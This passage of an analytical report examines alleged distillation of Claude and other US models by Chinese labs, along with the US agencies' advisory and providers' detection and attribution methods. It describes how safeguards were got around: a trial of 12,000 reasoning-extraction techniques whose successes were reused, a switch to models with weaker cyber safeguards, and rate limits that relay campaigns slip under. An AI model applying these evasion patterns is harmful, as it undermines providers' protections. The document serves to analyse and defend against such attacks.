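DeepSeek may have wanted much more data once it had a reliable way to extract reasoning, but part of the increase probably comes from a change in the kind of traffic. In February DeepSeek was asking Claude to grade answers and write out reasoning, perhaps often in a single exchange. Long coding sessions probably inflate the September count, as with MiniMax and Alibaba. If each task took 30 exchanges, 12.1 million exchanges would be about 400,000 tasks. That is still well over twice the February number, even if all 150,000 exchanges then were separate tasks.

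Better detection, rather than more activity by DeepSeek, could explain some of the rest. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers earlier in 2026 and may have missed most of DeepSeek's traffic before then. It may also have learned to recognise DeepSeek's requests in accounts that several companies shared, such as those in Alibaba's second pool.

DeepSeek's new count weakens Sokhansanj's argument that distillation is not decisive, because that argument relied on the company's small total in February. In the September figures, DeepSeek ranks third among the five companies with a count. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have received 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks, at least 19 times the fine-tuning data for R1. But many of these exchanges also served customers, and Anthropic did not say what share DeepSeek kept for training.

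### The trial of 12,000 requests

Anthropic says one company, which it does not name, tested Claude's defences with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The defences blocked the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the company then used those in a larger campaign.

If Anthropic's defences stopped 99 per cent of the techniques in the trial, about 120 still worked, and at 99.9 per cent about 12 did. The company needed only one, so a high rejection rate in the trial would not show that the defences had succeeded. The company could then send only requests of the kind that had worked, and the rejection rate in the main campaign might have been close to zero until Anthropic changed something.

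Each rejection also showed the company which technique to abandon. Google's idea of quietly making outputs worse for suspected distillers would have made such a test harder to interpret.

Thousands of attempts to reveal hidden reasoning are much easier to spot than a programmer's relayed questions, and a provider that noticed such a trial in time could close the gaps before the main campaign. Anthropic did not say whether it noticed the trial as it happened or found it later in old logs. It also did not give the trial's date or the size of the campaign that followed.

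### Zhipu's cleaning operation

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and then used Claude to clean them for training its GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning stage over ten days in June. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and says most of them were for cleaning, though 770,609 is less than half of that total. The figures would be consistent if the smaller one counts traces and each trace took two or more requests to clean, but Anthropic did not define either figure.

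Most of Zhipu's requests worked on text it already had, so its total is a poor guide to how much reasoning it obtained. Its daily average is also misleading because the rate changed. If more than 3 million of the 3.4 million exchanges came in ten days, Zhipu sent about 300,000 a day in that period and about 57,000 a day in the other seven days. Anthropic may have blocked some of the accounts, or Zhipu may have finished most of the job.

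If all the June traffic went through the 273 accounts that collected the reasoning, each account handled about 1,100 exchanges a day, roughly 200 times as many as an account in Moonshot's relay. A limit on requests per account could therefore catch Zhipu's accounts without catching any of Moonshot's.

Zhipu also had Claude judge the outputs of Zhipu's models, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. The Zyphra developer had called varied practice tasks and reliable checking the real bottlenecks in training. Zhipu was apparently using Claude for both, though Anthropic did not say how many tasks Claude wrote or whether they were good.

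### From Fable to less protected models

In a separate campaign before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu targeted cybersecurity skills. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a test system. They first tried to distil Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other generally available models. Anthropic says these safeguards made the attempts less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up.

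Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another US company, which Anthropic did not name. The other company's model solved the challenges, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded the solutions. Anthropic may have learned about the campaign against its competitor from the solutions Opus 4.6 was given to grade.

Anthropic writes that the employees switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Request logs can record a change of model but not the reason for it, so Anthropic had probably seen something the employees wrote, perhaps in a prompt, though it did not quote any such text.

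The switch is some of the clearest public evidence that a safeguard changed a distiller's behaviour. It is also an example of displacement, because Zhipu still got solutions from a leading American model and grades from Claude. Anthropic could extend Fable's safeguards to Opus 4.6, but that would make the older model somewhat less useful to honest security researchers, and Anthropic has no control over the other company's model.

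Anthropic did not say how many exchanges or accounts the cyber campaign involved, or how many days it lasted. It also did not say how good the stolen solutions were, or whether GLM 5.3 became better at hacking as a result.

### Xiaomi's free trial

Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to make training data, which it used for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's replies to its users. Xiaomi also used Claude to rebuild the software environments developers had been working in, turn long conversations into cleaner ones, invent both sides of new conversations, and judge the quality of answers.

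Many of the sessions came through routing services popular with developers in the United States and Europe. Xiaomi had offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a limited time and then extended the offer. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi did this to attract developers worldwide and use their sessions for distillation, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the free period was ending.

The timing suggests that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect logs, but it could also have offered the trial for ordinary commercial reasons and only later realised what it could do with them. AI companies often give new models away to win users. Both the timing and the extension fit either explanation. Anthropic did not mention a plan or message from before the launch that would settle the question.

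Xiaomi's campaign was the smallest of those with a reported number of exchanges. Its 1,500 accounts averaged about 13 requests a day each. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how useful they are, and 400,000 requests based on real developers' work may be more useful to a lab than several million based on invented questions.

### Transcripts for sale

Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for image recognition, bought conversations with Claude from third-party data vendors and included them in its training data. People had used Claude through an app or a routing service that recorded their messages and Claude's replies, and the recordings were later put up for sale.

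A lab that buys recorded exchanges with a model never uses the provider's API itself, so the provider has no account to ban or network address to trace. Suppose 10,000 programmers each ask Claude 50 questions through a reseller, which sells the 500,000 exchanges to a lab. The provider would not count any of them as distillation traffic unless it learned of the sale. It may identify the reseller and close its accounts, but the lab keeps the data and can buy more from another vendor.

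The provider's terms of service may also not bind a lab that only buys transcripts, because the lab may never have accepted them.

A lab that buys transcripts cannot choose the questions, and many will be repetitive or trivial. It also gets only what the original user received, normally a summary of the reasoning rather than the full trace. Limiting what Claude reveals to everyone therefore still offers some protection when detection cannot.

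Anthropic probably noticed SenseTime because the company also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. The code could have shown Anthropic where the data came from, although Anthropic did not say that this was how it knew. A more careful buyer of transcripts could have kept this evidence from Anthropic by using another model for that work. The lack of an exchange count for SenseTime is therefore partly unavoidable, but Anthropic could have said how much SenseTime used Claude directly.

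Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, which does not disclose any relationship to MiniMax and offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic thinks the purpose is to collect customers' exchanges with those models for training. If so, the data costs MiniMax little, because customers pay for the access and supply the questions.

Anthropic gives some weight to the service's lack of Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people in China can use Chinese models without a reseller, so any proxy service might reasonably specialise in American ones. The service's ownership matters more, since an AI lab has few reasons to sell its competitors' models in secret. But Anthropic did not name the shell company or explain how it had linked the company to MiniMax, and it did not claim to have seen MiniMax train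 on the conversations.

In February MiniMax had the largest count, at more than 13 million exchanges. The September report gives no number for it. MiniMax's direct campaign may have stopped, Anthropic may have stopped detecting it, or the traffic may now come from the shell company's customers and be hard to classify.

### What Anthropic could read

The relays also sent private information to Anthropic. Its investigators found that a Kimi user, probably affiliated with China's armed forces, had loaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company had shared internal code and working login details from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek relayed login details for a Russian government database, a technology company's plans for its flagship AI programme, and work on a police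 system that compares people's movements with police records. Xiaomi's replays contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages.

Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that the labs mistreated their customers, and says the practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the labs' own terms. That seems fair if customers did not know their requests were being rerouted, but Anthropic is not entirely consistent about whether they knew. It says in its general discussion that labs rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in the Moonshot case it says it does not know whether Moonshot notified anyone.

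The examples also show how closely Anthropic examined the conversations. It had good reason to, since the requests came from fraudulent accounts and investigators had to establish what they were. Any provider that uses content to recognise distillation will also examine some conversations from honest customers whom it suspects by mistake. But the people in these examples had never chosen to deal with Anthropic, and the public learns little about distillation from a police engineer's project, except that DeepSeek relayed it.

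Anthropic did not name the individuals, or say how long it kept their data or whether it warned the organisations whose login details it had received. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" across the cases in its threat report. It is unknown whether that included the Chinese surveillance footage or the Russian login details, but the Chinese and Russian governments would probably assume that it did.

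According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the routing of sensitive user data to Claude. Jing Yang, one of the article's reporters, explained in a post that Stan quotes that the regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on these two because of the examples Anthropic had published. Alibaba ran a much larger campaign, but Anthropic did not accuse it of passing on customers' conversations.

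*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report came out, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed similar American allegations as groundless and called distillation a common, neutral technique. The investigation is consistent with that position, because a regulator can accept distillation and still object to Chinese data leaving the country. It could also test Anthropic's claims in a way that no American outsider can, since the regulator can question the companies' staff. By 22 September the regulator had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty. Moonshot had declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's accusations, and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours, according to 林.

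## The joint advisory of the NSA, CISA and FBI

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its report on seven Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, in which they accused six companies of distilling American models and listed models for each company. The agencies can collect intelligence that no provider has, so they could in principle have confirmed the providers' claims independently. They confirmed these claims only in part, because they seldom indicated the source of a claim and some of their dates cannot be right.

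### From the April memorandum to the advisory

The advisory cites a White House memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the methods he described were coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). ASIS International reported that Kratsios said the government planned to tell US AI companies about such attempts, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop best practices.

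According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill on these attacks the day before the memorandum. The bill would require the government to assess the attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

TechRadar reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The cable may have relied on Anthropic's post from February, which accused the same three companies. The September advisory added Alibaba, Z.AI (Zhipu) and StepFun, a Shanghai AI company that Anthropic has not publicly accused.

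### The companies and the models

| Company | Period | American models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing and agents, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation, for Qwen |
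| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, several GPT-5 models | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The advisory lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as users of Gemini. Any of them could have run the 100,000-prompt campaign Google described in February, but Google blamed private companies and researchers all over the world, so someone else could easily have sent the prompts.

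CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on Moonshot's list, but two of the entries are the same model, because "Nano Banana" is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Another entry, gpt-oss-20b, is a model whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on the answers without any fraudulent accounts.

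The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". Taken literally, this is surprisingly low. The February campaigns against Claude alone would come to 166 to 414 billion tokens under Nathan Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange, and Anthropic's September count for Alibaba was 151 million exchanges. The agencies probably meant the phrase loosely, but it gives outsiders no new measure of scale.

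The agencies nevertheless concluded from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The amount of data a company collects does not show how much its models depend on that data, and the agencies did not compare distillation with the companies' other work, such as reinforcement learning.

### What the Chinese government is supposed to have known

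The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In formal US intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, though the agencies may not have used the word in that sense.

The agencies' claim that Chinese officials knew about the distillation is also a modest one, since any official in Beijing who followed the news knew by the end of February 2026 that Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs. The claim would matter more if the agencies had shown that officials knew in 2024, or that they helped. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop therefore goes further than the agencies' own summary when it describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by China's leaders.

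Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Signs of a shared subscription

Some of the agencies' most specific advice concerns subscriptions. They reported that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Providers should therefore watch for:

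- usage out of proportion to the subscription
- new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows
- throughput on the scale of a whole enterprise

Providers price a personal plan assuming that one person will use it for part of the day. A team sharing the plan can use it around the clock. Heavy use from the start also suggests distillation, because most new subscribers take a while to find uses for a model. A distiller already has the software and the list of questions, and has reason to hurry before the provider closes the account.

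Honest customers can look like this too. A programmer who switches a set of coding agents from a rival model might hit the limit on the first night and leave the agents running until morning. eSecurity Planet warns that large business workloads can also produce some of the same signals.

These signs should work well against campaigns that make heavy use of a few accounts, as Zhipu's did, but would probably miss Moonshot's relay, which spread its traffic thinly across accounts. The advisory's other signs, particularly similar registration and payment details across accounts, look more useful against campaigns like Moonshot's.

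The agencies also recommended subtly altering responses to suspected distillers and sharing intelligence among model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would need. Anthropic had asked senators for clearer antitrust guidelines three months earlier for much the same reason.

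### Dates that do not fit

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed.

| American model | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could realistically have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
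| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (22 September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

The remaining two entries are probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, though they are listed as "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI models. The first could also be the older GPT-4o mini. At most three of the 12 models could therefore have helped train the original R1.

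If "V3" includes later versions up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. No version of R1 is recent enough for that, because DeepSeek last updated it in May 2025 and then combined the two lines in V3.1.

But the stated period cannot be right, whichever DeepSeek version is meant. DeepSeek could not have bought answers from Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because those models were not out yet. The simplest explanation is that the end date is wrong and should be late 2025. The newest model on the list came out at the end of September 2025, and the list includes none of the major models released in November, which suggests that the agencies' evidence dates from about that autumn.

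The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which would have been the obvious target for the extraction OpenAI described in its 2025 letter to the House committee. The agencies may have had no evidence about o1, or may have had some and left it out. The list therefore lends little support to OpenAI's oldest and most important accusation, which concerned the period before R1.

MiniMax's entry has a similar but smaller problem. The agencies said MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The claim could be true of M2.1, which came out in December. StepFun's dates are consistent with the models listed.

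The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. DeepSeek gave that figure for the final training run of the original V3, and stated in its technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the data would have added little. At GPT-4o's list price in late 2024, $10 per million output tokens, 6.4 billion tokens (Epoch AI's estimate of R1's fine-tuning data) would have cost $64,000, or about 1 per cent of $5.6 million. The criticism is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without American models, but the agencies did not estimate that.

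### Moonshot and Fable

The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already made this accusation, in June according to CyberScoop or in July according to the OECD. But in its report two days after the advisory, Anthropic connected Moonshot's relay mainly with Opus. It mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos model, and did not link that case to Moonshot.

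The two accounts may both be true. Anthropic's remark about Opus concerns the almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot relayed in ten days. That is equal to about 1.3 per cent of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic counted from May to July, and Anthropic did not say which models answered the rest. If 1 per cent of the 23 million went to Fable, Moonshot had 230,000 exchanges with that model, more than DeepSeek's total in February. An official could reasonably call that significant. Moonshot may also have reached Fable through a cloud platform, where Anthropic might see little of the traffic.

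Apart from Fable 5, every model the advisory lists for Moonshot was available by October 2025. The list omits later Claude Opus models, although Anthropic says Moonshot was sending most of its relayed requests to Opus in 2026. The Fable claim therefore probably came from a separate, newer source, perhaps the same one Kratsios used. If it was the same one, the advisory repeats his accusation without adding evidence for it. Moonshot may well have used Fable, but no public evidence shows how much it took or how much K3 gained.

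### How much the agencies found out for themselves

Part of the advisory closely follows Anthropic's February 2026 post. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, which fits Anthropic's description of one such network. The table separates the repeated details from the new ones. Its last column is an inference, since the agencies did not cite a source for each claim.

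| Detail in the advisory | In Anthropic's February post? | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek asked for the reasoning behind finished answers | Yes | Anthropic |
| MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Yes | Anthropic |
| Moonshot targeted agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Yes | Anthropic |
| MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product | No | Anthropic, in private |
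| Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Providers or US intelligence |
| StepFun spread its sessions over pools of employee accounts | No | Another provider or US intelligence |
| Distillers' software chose routes by price and availability | No | Possibly US intelligence |

The advisory's detail about MiniMax's trick with Claude Code is new, but it may not come from an independent source. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so it could have told the agencies about the trick.

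The accusation against StepFun is better evidence that the agencies had a source other than Anthropic. They accused StepFun of distilling four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, but does not name StepFun among the seven labs it accuses. Anthropic may have missed the campaign, failed to trace it to StepFun, or decided not to name StepFun. In the first two cases, the agencies must have learned about StepFun from someone else.

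The agencies also chose different cases than Anthropic did. They left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and their paragraph on Alibaba covers only late 2025, although Anthropic had told senators and the White House about a much larger Alibaba campaign in June 2026. The omission of that campaign suggests that the agencies did not simply copy Anthropic's files.

The agencies also said that distillers use central systems to send requests through APIs, cloud providers and other services, depending on availability and quotas (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). According to the agencies, these systems switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and distillers check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. A provider can see a request arrive, but its logs do not normally show why the sender chose that route or how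 the sender tested the answer.

Some of the model names also suggest inside information. Google would have little reason to report one of its models under two names, and OpenAI's logs would not normally show who was running gpt-oss-20b on their own machines. A mixed list like Moonshot's looks more like a reseller's menu or the settings of a lab's routing software. The NSA could have obtained such material, but so could a provider, since Chinese engineers sometimes ask Claude for help with their distillation code.

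The advisory therefore probably goes beyond what the companies had already said, and it adds credibility to the general claim that several Chinese labs distil American models. It gives much weaker support to any particular figure or campaign. The agencies could improve on this without exposing their sources by stating whether each claim comes from a provider, their own intelligence or both.

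## How the campaigns were recognised and tied to companies

Each provider's first published clue was different. Microsoft's researchers noticed the volume of data leaving OpenAI's API, Google described the wording and variety of the prompts, and Anthropic emphasised connections between accounts. Volume is the easiest of these to measure, but it exposes only distillers who use each account heavily. Identifying the company behind the accounts is a separate problem, and nearly every kind of evidence the providers cite for it has another plausible explanation.

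### Requests per account

Only Anthropic has published the figures needed to calculate a daily average per account. The table uses Anthropic's September 2026 report, except for the April to June row, which uses its letter to senators as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day | One request every |
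|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 | 100 seconds |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 | 5 minutes |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 | 56 minutes |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 | 4 hours 18 minutes |

The averages are rough because Anthropic gave most of these numbers as "more than" or "almost". Zhipu's average would be about 1,100 if the same accounts carried all its traffic in those ten days. DeepSeek is missing because Anthropic did not say how many accounts DeepSeek used in July, and the February campaigns are missing because Anthropic gave no dates for them.

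A daily limit of 200 requests per account would stop a typical Alibaba account in under six hours on the busiest day and a typical Zhipu account in about 17 hours, but a typical Xiaomi or Moonshot account would never reach it. The limit would also stop a legitimate programmer whose coding agent finished ten tasks of 30 steps each in a day. Catching a typical Moonshot account would require a limit of about six requests a day, which many people exceed in one conversation.

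The averages also assume that every account stayed open for the whole period, which is unlikely. This hardly matters for Moonshot, whose accounts averaged about 56 requests each in total. Even an account that sent all 56 in one day would have looked like somebody using a chatbot at work.

A per-account limit still makes large campaigns more expensive. To send 3 million requests in a day at Moonshot's rate per account, Alibaba would have needed about 540,000 accounts. But a distiller who can afford enough accounts can stay under any limit that ordinary customers would tolerate, so the provider has to look at how the accounts are related and what their requests contain.

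### Links between accounts and repeated prompts

Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts in February by their shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It published less about what connected Moonshot's 5,380 accounts. Most of these appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but Claude has many legitimate customers in both countries, so location alone would not identify them.

Repeated text can also link accounts. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which would have made its traffic fairly easy to group. Moonshot's relay carried real customers' questions, which had no common template. But those customers thought they were using Kimi, and Claude normally identifies itself as Claude, so Moonshot may have added the same instruction about the model's name to requests from every account. Anthropic did not say whether it found such an instruction.

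The way Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's reasoning may also have made their campaigns easier to recognise. Both reused material from one session in another, and a provider could in principle look for such reuse whatever the customer asked about.

Connected accounts and repetitive prompts do not always mean distillation. In its September report, Anthropic also described a network of fake dating apps that sent Claude about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day, close to Zhipu's average of 200,000. The operators used Chinese resellers and throwaway accounts, and they gave Claude standing instructions for playing invented people. A detector based only on volume, fraudulent accounts and repetition could easily have classified this as distillation.

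The two cases differ in what the operators wanted from Claude. The dating apps needed flirtatious chat, while Zhipu wanted reasoning traces, grades and cleaned training data. A provider therefore has to examine the content as well, but the content can be ambiguous. Anthropic found that a single dating exchange looked like ordinary roleplay, with no sign of the fraud behind it.

### What the providers disclose about their classifiers

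A traffic classifier is an automated system that scores requests or accounts for signs of distillation. In February, Anthropic said it had built several of these, as well as "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that look for characteristic patterns of use. The only specific target it named was prompts that try to get Claude to write out its reasoning for use as training data. It had separate tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts.

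OpenAI also looks for attempts to extract reasoning, scoring of responses, and bulk synthetic data. Neither company lists data cleaning as a target, although Anthropic evidently recognised it in Zhipu's traffic. So either Anthropic's detection covers more than it has listed, or its investigators found the cleaning by reading the requests.

Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5. It says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is "confident that a set of requests" belongs to a distillation campaign or to some other unauthorised use of Claude. The word "set" suggests that it judges requests in groups. Because other unauthorised use is also grounds for a ban, Anthropic can ban a reseller's account without deciding whether anyone was distilling through it. It has to decide that only when it counts distillation exchanges or accuses a company.

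No provider has said what information its classifiers use, how much history they cover or how high a score must be to trigger action. Nor has any provider published recall or a false positive rate. Anthropic's word "confident" could mean 80 per cent or 99.9 per cent. It is also unclear which campaigns were first detected by a classifier and which by a human investigator or through a tip from another company.

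*Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reported that outside security researchers had discovered one of the few known inputs to detection when they found that Anthropic's coding tool covertly flagged users by time zone and proxy use. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said this was an experiment, launched in March, to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). He added that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had planned to remove the feature.

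Both inputs can be used to find customers who break Anthropic's location rule, but neither is evidence of distillation. Finding those customers may be a useful first step if investigators then check what they are doing.

### Evidence that points to a company

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgement, since no provider has published one.

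| Evidence | Case | What it can show | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that reveals an internal pipeline | Alibaba and SenseTime, by implication | Who is building a training system, and perhaps for which model | The work belongs to a contractor, or to a customer whose requests somebody relayed |
| Request metadata matched to staff | DeepSeek and Moonshot, February | A particular employee probably used the account | The employee acted alone, or somebody copied their details |
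| Sightings by other companies | Some of the February campaigns | The same group used several providers | Both companies saw the same reseller |
| Payment details | DeepSeek, February | One party paid for many accounts | The payer was a reseller or used stolen cards |
| IP addresses | The February campaigns | Accounts shared a route or location | Unrelated customers used the same proxy |
| Timing against product launches | MiniMax, February | The campaign fits the company's plans | Coincidence |

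Payment details and IP addresses have the same weakness, because a reseller supplies both. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been wrong to attribute all their traffic to Alibaba. CNAS notes that CloseAI, the reseller that budgets for bans, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. If the claim is true, a payment trail that ended at CloseAI would be consistent with any of the three.

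These signs can also be weaker evidence than they appear, because they may have the same cause. Suppose 500 accounts share a payment card, a set of IP addresses and a way of splitting traffic. If a reseller set up the accounts, that explains all three similarities, so they aren't independent reasons to connect the accounts with one lab. None of them identifies the reseller's customer, which requires evidence from the requests themselves.

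Metadata that matches an employee's public profile is much more specific, but it does not show that the company organised the activity. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Claude Code became popular among programmers in China despite Anthropic's restrictions. Alibaba's staff apparently used it until the company banned it. Ten engineers who each ran coding agents at 500 exchanges a day could reach DeepSeek's February total of 150,000 in a month without their employer planning it.

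Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day would have required 6,000 such engineers. A technology group of its size might employ that many programmers, so even 3 million exchanges do not by themselves rule out ordinary use by staff. The fixed instruction makes ordinary use very unlikely, because thousands of people working separately would not all add the same text to their requests.

Content that reveals a training pipeline is stronger evidence because it can identify both the organisation and the purpose. An outsider would struggle to fake a company's training scripts and would seldom have a reason to.

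Relaying can make even detailed internal documents misleading. DeepSeek relayed another Chinese technology company's plans for its flagship AI programme, and anyone who read only those documents would reasonably have concluded that the other company was using Claude. Anthropic avoided that mistake, presumably because it had other evidence of where the request came from, but it did not describe any.

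Sightings by other companies may not be independent evidence of who ran a campaign, because Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. A company that finds accounts from Anthropic's list in its own logs has confirmed that the accounts exist, but may be relying on Anthropic for the name of the lab behind them. The joint advisory, which names five of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, may also rely on Anthropic for those names.

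Timing is the weakest evidence because AI companies release models so often. If ten Chinese labs could be behind a campaign and each releases a major model every three months, a lab that wasn't involved still has a one-in-three chance of releasing one in the month after the campaign. If each lab starts with a one-in-ten chance of being responsible, a matching release raises that chance to only one in four, even if the responsible lab was certain to release a model that month. Anthropic used timing sensibly in the MiniMax case, to check an attribution it had already made on other grounds.

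Anthropic said in both February and September that it had "high confidence" in its attributions, but it never defined the phrase. US intelligence agencies use it to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Anthropic may mean the same thing, or that an error is very unlikely, or simply that its investigators agreed. It used the phrase for campaigns with very different published evidence.

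The confidence needed to tie a campaign to a company also depends on the intended response. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says the US government can put a company on its Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American interests. The article calls this a relatively low threshold and says the February disclosures appear to meet it. A criminal conviction would require far more, including evidence that the defence could examine.

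Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence it used but published almost none of the evidence itself, so outsiders cannot examine most of it. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic published domain names and an IP address that other companies could look for in their own records. It published nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns, possibly to protect its methods or the legitimate customers who share those proxies.

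### From access to training

Even a correct attribution shows only that a company obtained a model's outputs. To show that the company trained a model on them, a provider would need evidence from inside the company or from the finished model. The public cases differ a good deal in how close they come to showing this.

Google's evidence does not establish which company was responsible or whether the outputs were used to train a model. OpenAI went further, telling lawmakers that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs "for distillation", which is a claim about their purpose. Anthropic saw MiniMax collect data and then release a model in February, but this does not prove that the data was used to train the model. In the September report, Anthropic wrote that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline, but stated without qualification that Alibaba's transcripts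 helped to train three versions of Qwen.

The evidence of training is probably strongest for SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. If it did, Anthropic could have seen the purchased transcripts being used in a run.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes successful training plausible, but it doesn't show what any lab did with the data.

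Evidence from outside the providers is more general. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also says that Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. These remarks suggest that people in Chinese AI regard the practice as common, but do not support any of the specific accusations.

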